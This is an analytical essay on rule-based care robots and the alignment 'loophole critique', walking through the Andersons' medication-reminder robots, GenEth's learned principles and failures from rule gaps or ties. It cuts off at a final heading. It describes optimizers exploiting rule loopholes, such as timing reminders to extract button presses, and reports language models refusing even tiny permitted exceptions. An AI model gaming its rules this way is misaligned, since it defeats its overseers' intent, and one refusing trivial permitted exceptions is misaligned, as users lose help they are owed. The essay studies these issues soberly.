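# Do Loopholes Matter for Limited Machines? Rule-Based Care Robots and the Alignment Critique

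## The dispute over rules for limited machines

Machine ethics is a research field in which philosophers and computer scientists try to make machines choose ethically acceptable actions, often by giving them explicit principles. It concerns the conduct of the machine itself, unlike the larger body of work on how people ought to build and use machines. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) traces the field's philosophical foundations to a 2005 symposium. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) counts 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or had described in enough detail for someone else to build.

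A rule-based design gets its ethical behaviour from explicit rules or ranked duties that it applies when choosing an action. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, gives the example of a wheelchair that steers itself. An impatient user may take over the controls and go faster, because the design gives some weight to the user's independence. But safety always ranks above independence, so if the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and steers itself again.

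Elderly care became a popular setting for trying such designs, partly for practical reasons. Poulsen points to a global shortage of caregivers, and two of his co-authors, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, argue that a robot assistant can help someone who wants to stay at home when no trained person is available. The Andersons later programmed a small humanoid robot to decide when to remind a patient about medication.

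Care work also supplies small, ordinary dilemmas with few possible answers. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes one called the Medication Dilemma. A robot reminds a resident to take a medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still untouched. Another reminder may protect the resident's health, but it also puts pressure on their freedom to refuse. Machine ethicists have used many variations of this case. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) presents a similar dilemma, in which a man in a care home asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. Medical ethics also offers a short list of widely accepted principles to start from. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out a drawback of relying on familiar cases. Implementations cluster in very few domains,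 and people do not expect the same ethics from a healthcare robot as from a self-driving car.

### The loophole critique

A loophole is an action that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The workshop paper *Loopholes* reports, based on a survey of parents, that children start using loopholes at around five or six.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, argue that explicit ethical rules will not restrain a strong optimizer, because it will find their loopholes. This argument is called the loophole critique. An optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions for the one that scores highest on some objective. A rule removes some actions from the search, and the optimizer continues to search among the rest. If the objective conflicts with the purpose of the rule, the best-scoring action that remains may be one that whoever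 wrote the rule would have forbidden if they had thought of it. A good tax lawyer uses loopholes in a similar way, legally avoiding a tax on one kind of transaction by rearranging the client's affairs into another kind. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, made the comparison with lawyers and expected far worse from a machine.

Suppose a reminder robot must get the patient to acknowledge every reminder before the day ends. The rule is meant to ensure that the patient swallows the pill, but the robot could satisfy the wording by issuing its reminder during the patient's favourite television programme, when the patient will press the button just to stop the noise.

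### What machine ethicists took for granted

Whether a robot would ever do this depends on what sort of machine it is. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), then visiting fellows at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risks of highly capable AI, identified four assumptions that machine ethicists made, mostly without stating them, about the machines they had in mind. For each assumption, they described the design problem that arises if it is false.

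| Assumption | Design problem if it fails |
|---|---|
| Humans design the machine, and it cannot alter its own architecture. | The machine must have goals that it would not wish to rewrite. |
| Humans stay more powerful than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate. | The machine must prefer the outcomes that humanity prefers for their own sake, since it could impose its preferences by force. |
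| Tests take place in surroundings that closely resemble those of deployment. | Motives that produced harmless behaviour at one stage may produce catastrophic behaviour later, as the machine's knowledge, abilities and incentives change. |
| Design proceeds in small steps, with ample human supervision. | A sudden jump in intelligence could leave the machine free to act on whatever goals it has at that moment. |

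Shulman and colleagues accepted that these assumptions describe the near future well, but they were concerned about how much the rules depend on them. A crude rule can produce good conduct for years if the machine's surroundings stay as the rule's author pictured them. Part of what looks like the machine's goal is then a fact about its surroundings and is not written in its program.

They explained the point with a distinction from the writer Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* has rules that specify an action for each stimulus, such as "if it is eight o'clock and the pillbox is still shut, give a reminder." It is a function from situations to actions, *a* = *f*(*s*), and does not include outcomes. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, compares today's healthcare robots to automatic teller machines for this reason. The programmers use ethical principles to write the rules,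 and the robot only matches facts to actions.

A *choice machine* has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For every action *a*, the machine multiplies the utility *U* of each outcome *o* by the probability that *a* will lead to it, and adds up the results. It then takes the action that maximizes this total, Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*). Many machines fall in between, with some goals stated and others left implicit in the rules.

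The situation-action machine is rigid and copes badly with anything new. The choice machine copes well because it works back from outcomes, but this also means it can choose an action that nobody listed. If *U* counts acknowledgements, the television trick can score highest even if no programmer thought of it. The loophole critique therefore applies mainly to choice machines. Still, Shulman and colleagues recommended building something close to a choice machine once AI becomes very capable, with values that fully reflect those of humanity, reasoning that a fixed list of responses fails in unfamiliar conditions. A utility function can still rank actions in those conditions, but it has to be correct for the machine to choose well.

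### Five limits that "weak" runs together

Defenders of rules for care robots usually have in mind what might be called a *weak agent*: a system with a short list of actions, a narrow domain and little or no search for new ways to reach a goal. These properties need not occur together, as two machines discussed in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* show. A toaster does no searching and has no representation of its purpose, so it will heat a cloth as readily as a slice of bread. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, was too narrow to play checkers, yet its own programmers could not predict its moves because it computed the consequences of a move more accurately than they could. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also treat such properties separately, describing AI agents on four scales: autonomy,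 efficacy (roughly, the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality.

For rule-based care robots, five limits matter, and each would stop the television trick at a different point, if it stopped it at all.

Having few actions helps when a loophole needs an action the robot lacks, such as pressing the acknowledgement button on the patient's behalf. The television trick, however, needs only the ability to remind. Even a short list of actions also allows many plans once timing counts. A robot that picks one of three options every half hour over a sixteen-hour day has 3³² possible days, or nearly two million billion. Whether loopholes matter therefore depends on the *action set*, which is all the actions or plans that a system can actually consider and carry out. A robot that decides one step at a time considers very few of those possible days.

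A narrow domain works by limiting the information the robot has. If the robot registers only the clock, the pillbox and the button, it has no information about television and cannot aim its reminders at the programme. If it can learn, it might still find that reminders at eight get quick presses.

A robot that does little search may not use the loophole even when it could. If it chooses only between reminding now and waiting, it never compares eight o'clock with nine. It may interrupt the programme by chance one evening, but it has no procedure for working out that it should do so every evening.

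A machine with no objective to maximize also has no incentive to exploit loopholes. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. A driverless underground train follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation, whereas a reinforcement learning system tries different behaviours until it finds the one that maximizes a signal, which is only a stand-in for the task. Without such a signal, a robot gains no more from ten acknowledgements than from two.

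Human supervision corrects the robot's choice only after the robot has made it. A nurse who counts the pills will notice that there are more acknowledgements than missing pills, and someone can then change the rule. A nurse who reads only the log of acknowledgements will miss the problem, because the log will look perfect.

Anyone who defends a set of rules on the grounds that the robot is weak therefore has to say which of these limits the defense depends on, because an upgrade can remove one and leave the other four in place.

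### The two positions

Machine ethicists can reply that the loophole critique concerns machines they were not building. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about a "machine superoptimizer" that could reach its goals in almost any environment. The Andersons, in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, wrote about robots for "specific, limited domains", and added that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about the right answer. Poulsen wants care robots to have only "limited moral freedom", meaning that they make ethical decisions within predetermined scenarios. As late as 2019, the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that the only machines that reasoned explicitly about ethics were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

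The other side concedes much of this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that the safety issues of an AI operating within one domain are relatively easy to envisage, and they treat safety across thousands of unforeseen contexts as a qualitatively different problem. Reference works also separate the two subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers machine ethics and superintelligence in separate sections, and Tolmeijer and colleagues left the term "Friendly AI" out of their search because it describes theoretical work.

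The opposing position is that the limits will lapse, so a design has to be judged without them. Shulman and colleagues gave a reason to expect the lapse to be sudden. People can copy software freely wherever there is hardware to run it, so one machine capable of AI research could soon become a vast number, and each advance they made would improve the researchers themselves. Because safety could become critical before anyone had done the necessary work, Shulman and colleagues concluded that the work should start early.

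This is a strong argument about where research effort should go but a weaker one about a particular robot on a ward, because a leap in AI elsewhere does not change a pill reminder's program. The robot's limits end when somebody installs a more capable controller, and machine ethicists have had their own reasons to want one. In the same article where they rely on limited domains, the Andersons also call for robots that apply ethical principles to "new and unanticipated situations". Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the 2019 collection, places machines on a spectrum from toasters to general AI and finds it implausible that development will come to a hard stop somewhere along it.

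Methods have moved in that direction too. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe machine ethics and value alignment as overlapping disciplines and report a recent trend in both towards reinforcement learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that work on artificial moral agents should not be isolated from AI safety and alignment. Researchers who train robots to maximize a signal have chosen to give up one of the five limits, even if the robot's task stays narrow.

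### Two meanings of "adequate"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "adequate". Calling a set of rules adequate can mean that the system will not find and take an action that follows the rules but defeats their purpose. It can also mean that the rules are good enough for the job, which allows for some failures as long as people have reason to accept them.

Van Lier and colleagues argue for a standard of the second type. They write about robots that, unlike a pill reminder, keep learning after their makers release them. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but low structures and soft ground can make serious accidents rare. Van Lier and colleagues likewise consider misalignment acceptable when the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and when people can revise their assessment of it. They also warn that even a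 system very closely aligned with human values might learn some behaviour that people find unacceptable.

Perhaps no rule set can meet a demand for guarantees. Brundage argues in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. His reasons include the agents' limited computing power and the complexity of the world, both of which apply to a simple robot at least as much as to a clever one.

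In practice, one meaning can apply without the other. A robot that issues reminders from a fixed timetable exploits nothing, but it is inadequate for the job if a doctor halves the dose and nobody updates the timetable, because it will keep reminding the patient to take the old dose. A robot with a known gap in its rules, such as the one about acknowledgements, may still serve well in a home where a nurse counts the pills every evening.

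## How a medication-reminder robot chooses an action

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, spent more than a decade developing ethical principles for care robots. They published enough detail for a reader to trace a single decision from the sensor readings to the action and look for where a loophole could arise.

### The Nao reminder robot

The Andersons' first robot was a Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. By 2010 it could walk up to a patient, bring a medicine, talk with the patient and e-mail an overseer, typically a physician. They wrote in Scientific American that, to their knowledge, no earlier robot had relied on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

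The physician gives the robot five pieces of information: when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, the greatest good expected from the medicine, and how many hours it would take for the patient to lose that good. Harm and good are graded coarsely. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, give "none", "some" and "considerable" as examples for harm.

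The robot has to balance three duties: to see that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. (The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult.) Each is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a *prima facie duty*, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The robot violates the duty to respect autonomy if it reminds the patient too often or alerts the physician too soon.

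The robot uses the physician's figures to adjust its score for each duty as the hours pass. If missing a heart drug could do considerable harm within eight hours, the case against waiting grows stronger through the morning. It hardly changes for a vitamin that has little benefit and is harmless to miss.

The robot chooses an action by applying a principle to these scores. A learning program derived the principle from example cases while the Andersons were designing the software, and it doesn't change while the robot is at work. It says that the robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. In practice, the robot issues a reminder once the scores make reminding preferable. It notifies the physician only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Otherwise it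 accepts the refusal.

The Andersons also imagined a more versatile successor called EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare robot", which does the rounds of an assisted-living facility. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes how EthEl tells a resident that it is time for a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and EthEl agrees to wait. When it comes back, he ignores it. A doctor has by then indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so EthEl goes to find a nurse. EthEl uses the same principle and the same list of actions both times, but acts differently because the harm at stake has changed.

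### Learning a principle from cases

The Nao robot's principle descends from MedEthEx, a program that gives ethical advice to healthcare workers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, designed it for one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the healthcare worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

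With three duties and a few grades for each, this dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx learned from four of them. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept the refusal. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have it, and the right answer is to try again to change his mind. From the four cases, the program derived the principle that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

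The program extrapolated its answers to the other 14 cases by applying its rule wherever it had no counterexample. Anderson and colleagues expected to revise the rule whenever a counterexample turned up. This is a bold way to generalize, but an ethicist can check all 18 cases in an afternoon.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) generalized the method in *GenEth*, a tool that builds a principle for any domain through a dialogue with an ethicist. GenEth represents everything in whole numbers. A *feature* is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, and its number is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature comes with a duty to minimize or maximize it, whose number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. GenEth represents an action as a list, or tuple, of its duty scores. A case compares two actions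 by subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.

The Andersons' healthcare paper gives an example with two duties, to minimize harm and to respect autonomy, in that order. A patient is refusing a medicine, and the robot has to choose whether to notify the overseer.

- Not notifying allows some harm and respects the patient's wishes: (−1, 1).
- Notifying prevents the harm and overrides the patient's wishes: (1, −1).
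- Preventing harm matters more here, so notifying is the better action, and the case is (1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2).

The difference Δ*dᵢ* is action *a*₁'s score on duty *i* minus action *a*₂'s score. A principle consists of alternative sets of lower bounds on these differences. Action *a*₁ is preferable to *a*₂ if, for at least one set of bounds *v*, Δ*dᵢ* ≥ *vᵢ* for every duty *i*.

To find the bounds, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules that hold for every positive example and no negative one. Each case supplies a positive example, here (2, −2), and a negative one, its mirror image (−2, 2), which would mean preferring not to notify. GenEth first sets every bound to the lowest possible value, (−2, −2), so that the principle accepts both examples. It then raises the bounds until the negative example fails. Raising the bound on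 harm to −1 is enough, because the negative example's value for harm is −2.

The resulting rule is far too permissive, and a second case will expose it. Suppose the medicine hardly matters, so that no harm is at stake whatever the robot does. Notifying scores (0, −1), not notifying scores (0, 1), and the ethicist prefers not notifying. The new positive example is (0, 2) and the new negative one is (0, −2). The bounds so far, (−1, −2), accept both. GenEth can raise the bound on autonomy to −1 to exclude the negative example, but (2, −2) then fails as well. So it adds an alternative set of bounds, starting again from the lowest values, and raises the bound on harm to 1. Only (2, −2) passes that. The principle now reads:

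Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, **or** Δharm ≥ 1

Here "harm" stands for the duty to minimize harm, so a higher number means better protection. An action is preferable if it protects the patient better, or if it is not much worse at protecting the patient and does not greatly reduce their autonomy.

The principle GenEth learned for medication reminders has the same structure, with benefit as a third duty. It adds Δbenefit ≥ 3 as an alternative condition and requires Δbenefit ≥ −3 in the part about autonomy. Benefit scores run from −2 to 2, so the difference between two actions reaches 3 only when a lot of good is at stake. As in the Nao robot's principle, a small benefit therefore never justifies notifying the overseer against the patient's wishes, but a large one does.

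The program also helps ethicists find out which features matter. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the numbers must leave out some difference between them, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver. They widened two scales from ±1 to ±2 because of a case with a bale of hay in the road and another vehicle close behind.

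The Andersons rejected a simpler design that would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results, because they had proved that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate to one another. Their robots therefore have no single total that many small benefits could raise.

### Ten perceptions, six actions, seven duties

In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz presented a larger eldercare robot in 2017. It has ten perceptions: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning. It can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient and bring the medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, and return to a position where it waits for tasks ("seek task").

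*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot turns perceptions into an action. The robot first reduces its sensor data and the overseer's instructions to a yes or no for each perception. A decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests, then scores each action on each of seven duties. A learning program built this tree too, from examples the project's ethicist supplied. Finally, the robot uses the principle to rank the six actions and carries out the top one.

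The 2017 slides show the scores for one situation. A score of 1 means the action satisfies the duty to some extent, −1 means it violates the duty to some extent, and −2 means it violates the duty a lot.

| Duty | Charge | **Remind** | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
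| Minimize harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximize good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimize non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Remind" wins. The principle that Liao and colleagues print in full has ten alternative sets of bounds, and one of them is enough to put "remind" above all five rivals:

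(1, −3, 0, −2, −4, −4, 0)

An action meets these bounds if it is at least 1 better than its rival at honouring commitments, no more than 3 worse on readiness, no worse on harm, no more than 2 worse at doing good, and no worse at preventing immobility. The two bounds of −4 have no effect, because no difference can be lower. The closest rival to "remind" is "seek task", which leaves the robot free to help someone else. "Remind" minus "seek task" is (2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which exactly meets the bound on doing good.

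None of the five rival actions can beat "remind" in return. Each is 2 worse than "remind" at honouring commitments, and none of the ten sets of bounds allows an action to be more than 1 worse on that duty. Anyone with the matrix and the principle can confirm the choice by hand.

Liao and colleagues also consider a case in which it is time for the medicine, the robot has already given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Another reminder now satisfies no duty. Warning the patient and notifying the overseer both help to prevent harm, and they score the same on everything except autonomy, which notifying violates more seriously. The robot therefore warns the patient first and notifies the overseer only if the warning gets no positive response.

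Sometimes which of two actions is better depends on which set of bounds is used. The principle then ranks neither above the other, and the robot may do either.

### Where a loophole would have to enter

Ten yes/no perceptions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. This is an upper limit because some combinations should never occur, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. For each combination, the decision tree produces one matrix and the principle produces one ranking. A computer could print a table of 1,024 rows, each showing a combination and its top-ranked action or tied actions. Someone who spent thirty seconds on each row would finish in about eight and a half hours.

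The robot is therefore a situation-action machine in Drescher's sense, even though its program refers to duties and consequences. The duties are a compact way to write the table, and they allow the robot to justify its choices, but it still ranks the six actions for the present moment without considering what it will perceive an hour after each one. The Nao robot of 2010 is a little harder to tabulate because its scores change as the hours pass, but it does not look ahead either.

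The 2017 robot cannot use either trick with the acknowledgement button. It chooses an action by sorting a fixed list, and pressing the button for the patient is not on that list, however well it would score. The robot can give reminders, but it cannot time one for the patient's favourite programme because none of its ten perceptions concerns television. It also gains nothing from a quick acknowledgement, because its scores come from the ethicist's examples and pressing the button does not change them.

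The loophole critique also assumes that a robot has an objective that competes with its ethical rules. The Andersons gave their robots no such objective, and the robots choose actions by applying the ethical principle. The Andersons considered this a strength for a different reason, since a robot that only checked whether its actions were permissible might never do anything to help.

The robot can still make mistakes, because a listed action may be a poor choice in a particular situation, or may follow the wording of a rule but accidentally defeat its purpose. But as long as the robot's perceptions are correct and the seven duties cover what matters, the same mistake will appear in the same rows every time, where an inspector can find it. An optimizer's loophole is harder to find in advance because nobody has written it down.

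The table covers only the choice of action, and an action such as "remind" involves a whole series of movements and words. Anderson and Anderson do not regard these smaller steps as ethically significant in themselves, which is reasonable if a programmer has scripted them. But if an engineer replaced the script with a system that learned which tone of voice and which moment got the quickest response, the television trick could recur as part of "remind" without any change to the table's 1,024 rows.

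### The Ethical Turing Test

An inspector who reads the table also needs some idea of the right answers. The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence, to find out whether other experts shared the judgments in GenEth's principles. They compared the system's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

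Of the 140 answers, 123 agreed with the system, or about 88%. All five ethicists agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Most of the disagreement concerned patients who refuse treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma. The Andersons thought this domain too sensitive for an autonomous system in any case, and suggested that clearer wording would improve the result.

The headline figure makes the system look better than it should. About 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, and GenEth constructs its principles to reproduce the verdicts in those cases exactly. Agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the verdicts but gives no evidence about new cases. One of the five ethicists was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. If each question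 offered two actions, as GenEth's dilemmas do, guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

Anderson and Anderson presented this as a promising first result, which seems fair for the narrow question it addresses. The test is very small by current standards. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 8,000 household scenes, each with a realistic image and several plausible actions, to measure which values a robot's planning software favours when values such as autonomy and efficiency conflict. Even a larger test of the same kind would give the system a list of actions to choose from. It could show that a robot ranks those actions as ethicists would, but not what the robot would do if it could think of others.

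### Limited domains and unanticipated situations

The Andersons defend their approach mainly by arguing that a limited domain makes the ethics manageable. Ethicists can decide when a robot should repeat a reminder by agreeing about particular cases, without settling the major questions of moral theory, and the Andersons think they will usually agree. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), which reports on the system in both a simulated and a real robot, adds that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

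Anderson and Anderson would ban machines from deciding disputed cases, and they also think it would be unwise to let them operate in any domain where ethicists cannot reach a consensus. GenEth can at least show what the ethicists disagree about, because they must differ over which features are relevant, how strongly those features are present, or how much they count.

An adviser can follow this rule more easily than a robot can. MedEthEx could pass a hard decision to its user, but a robot in a patient's room is always doing something, and the Andersons point out that even basic choices, such as staying awake and using up the battery, have an ethical side. If the robot waits because ethicists disagree about whether it should remind the patient, it has in effect sided with those who think it should not. Its designers can make it call a person in contested cases, but then they must identify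 those cases in advance.

The Andersons wanted principles to cover unanticipated situations too, because they thought designers cannot foresee every decision a robot will face and forbidding everything doubtful would rule out a lot of useful work. Their healthcare paper mentions autonomous systems that can modify their own repertoire of actions, and proposes explicit principles as a way to manage them. Yet according to the 2015 paper, the method cannot start without "a defined set of ethically significant actions" and a score for every action on every duty.

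These positions are compatible if "unanticipated" means a new combination of familiar scores. Lower bounds apply to any combination, including ones that no ethicist has considered, which is an advantage over a list of cases. But the principle can rank a new action only after a person or program has scored it on the seven duties. Suppose an upgraded robot can press the acknowledgement button for the patient. An ethicist would see that this conceals a missed dose and would give it a bad score for harm. A program that scored it from the robot's existing perceptions might record a commitment honoured, a patient left undisturbed and no refusal, and the principle would then rank pressing the button above a real reminder.

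## Failures that need no clever machine

The Andersons' reminder robot does not look ahead and gains nothing from exploiting its rules, but it can still fail in several ordinary ways, some of which could kill a patient. Explicit rules can therefore be unsafe even without strong optimization.

### Wrong figures and wrong readings

The Nao robot relies on the physician's estimate of how long a missed dose takes to do harm. Suppose a patient should take a heart drug at eight in the morning, and missing it would harm him within eight hours, but the physician enters 80 hours by mistake. The patient says he will take it later, and the robot agrees. By four in the afternoon he is in danger, but the robot calculates that only a tenth of the time has passed. Its log will show no error because it has applied its principle correctly all day.

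A faulty perception can do the same damage. If the robot speaks to a patient who has taken out his hearing aid, it will record that it has reminded him, although he heard nothing. The 2017 robot chooses its action from a table of 1,024 rows, one for each combination of ten yes/no perceptions. A single misreading sends it to the wrong row, and the action listed there may not suit the actual situation. If each perception were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 90% of the time. Many of the wrong rows would still list the right action. Checking the table in advance would not prevent the remaining errors, because every row is correct for the situation it describes.

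### Features the robot cannot represent

Now suppose the patient refuses because yesterday's tablet made him so dizzy that he nearly fell. The robot treats this like any other refusal because it cannot perceive his reasons. Its harm score counts the harm of missing the drug but not the harm of taking it. As the hours pass, the robot's rules favor another reminder more strongly, and if he gives in, he may fall. Notifying the physician would be much better, because a physician can ask him why he refused.

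An ethicist using GenEth could add the missing feature, but only after noticing that the dizzy patient and the irritable one need different treatment. The robot cannot flag the difference because it represents both patients identically.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous gap in the rules for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. When the robot detects someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. The exception is meant to respect the person's autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for the person who most needs help. The repair limits the exception to responsive people, so the robot also needs a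 way to tell whether someone is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to check for a reply.

Gaps like this are common even in rules that people have carefully reviewed. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) studied 233 rules in nine sets, for systems that included ALMI and a robot that helps people dress. Small teams, drawn from a group that included an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. A program then searched for sequences of events that obeyed every rule but included something the team wanted to prevent. It found 38 genuine gaps, with at least one in every set, and took less than a minute per set on a laptop. However, it could check only for dangers that someone had listed, so it would also have missed any side effect that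 nobody had thought of.

### Rules that conflict or tie

Two sensible rules can also be impossible to obey together. If ALMI's user falls and declines help, the original rule forbids an emergency call for four minutes. Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but is forbidden to call until four minutes have passed. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar deadlock in health monitoring. A patient changes what they consent to while the system is tracking them outdoors. The controller gets stuck because the new consent rules out the tracking that the monitoring goal requires.

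A single rule can produce a tie when it applies to two people at once. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, A, could detect the hole. Another, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards it. Twice a second, A simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions and estimated how dangerous each would be for itself and for H. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for H, even at some risk to itself.

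With only one H in the arena, A succeeded every time. It drove into H's path, and H's own collision avoidance turned H away from the hole. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started H and H2 at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs of this version, A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post with the same title (Winfield, 2014).

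A had enough time to save at least one robot. In the failed runs, it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other almost immediately and changed course, losing so much time that it saved neither. It reran its simulation every half second and kept no memory of the last result, so nothing stopped it from abandoning a rescue it had begun. When it did succeed, it was usually by chance, because the robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, and A sometimes detected one danger first.

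Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is fair for the choice itself, but making a robot stick to its choice is an engineering problem. A could have tossed a coin and stuck to the result, which would have favoured neither robot and would probably have saved one of them in most runs.

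A does search among actions, so it has a kind of optimizer, but it failed because its search was too limited. A planner that compared whole rescues would have found that turning back and forth saves nobody. A reminder robot could fail in the same way if two residents at opposite ends of a corridor both needed urgent medicine. The Andersons' principle allows either action in a tie, and a robot that settled the tie again every few seconds might never leave the corridor.

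Delay can make a rule fail even without a tie. In one possible design for ALMI, the engineers accidentally gave the robot's current task priority over emergencies. Verification software found a sequence in which the robot kept fetching ingredients after a fall and called for help after five minutes instead of four.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Sometimes a robot has all the relevant facts and its rule still gives the wrong answer. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. Researchers later added that it should open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. Without that addition, the robot would refuse a panicking patient who was undressed.

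Two of the Andersons' programs differ on whether to make an exception when a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds. MedEthEx advises accepting the decision. Under GenEth's reminder principle, the robot would notify the overseer, because any advantage in preventing harm is enough, regardless of the loss of autonomy. A notification intrudes less than pressure to take the drug, but the patient cannot prevent it, however strong their conviction.

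People seem to judge exceptions by degrees. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 301 people about 25 reasons for jumping a queue, such as replacing a dropped spoon at a deli or needing sugar urgently because of diabetes. Support varied gradually from one reason to the next. This pattern did not fit a simple exception for people who don't want the main thing everyone is queuing for. The judgments were most closely related to what participants thought would happen if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue.

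The size of the violation matters too. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a survey of 303 people in which 92.3% would buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over the friend's price limit. About 60% would approve a delivery a hundredth of a mile outside the permitted area, but about 9% would approve one 15 miles outside it. Language models from 2024 and 2025 refused most exceptions, however small, so simple machines are not the only ones that follow rules rigidly.

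Both studies measure what people find acceptable, which may not be what is right, and neither concerns medicines. They still suggest a weakness in principles built from whole-number bounds. When no harm is at stake, the reminder principle switches from accepting a refusal to overriding it at a single point on the benefit scale. The ethicist's examples set that point, and it is the same for every patient.

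### One principle for every patient

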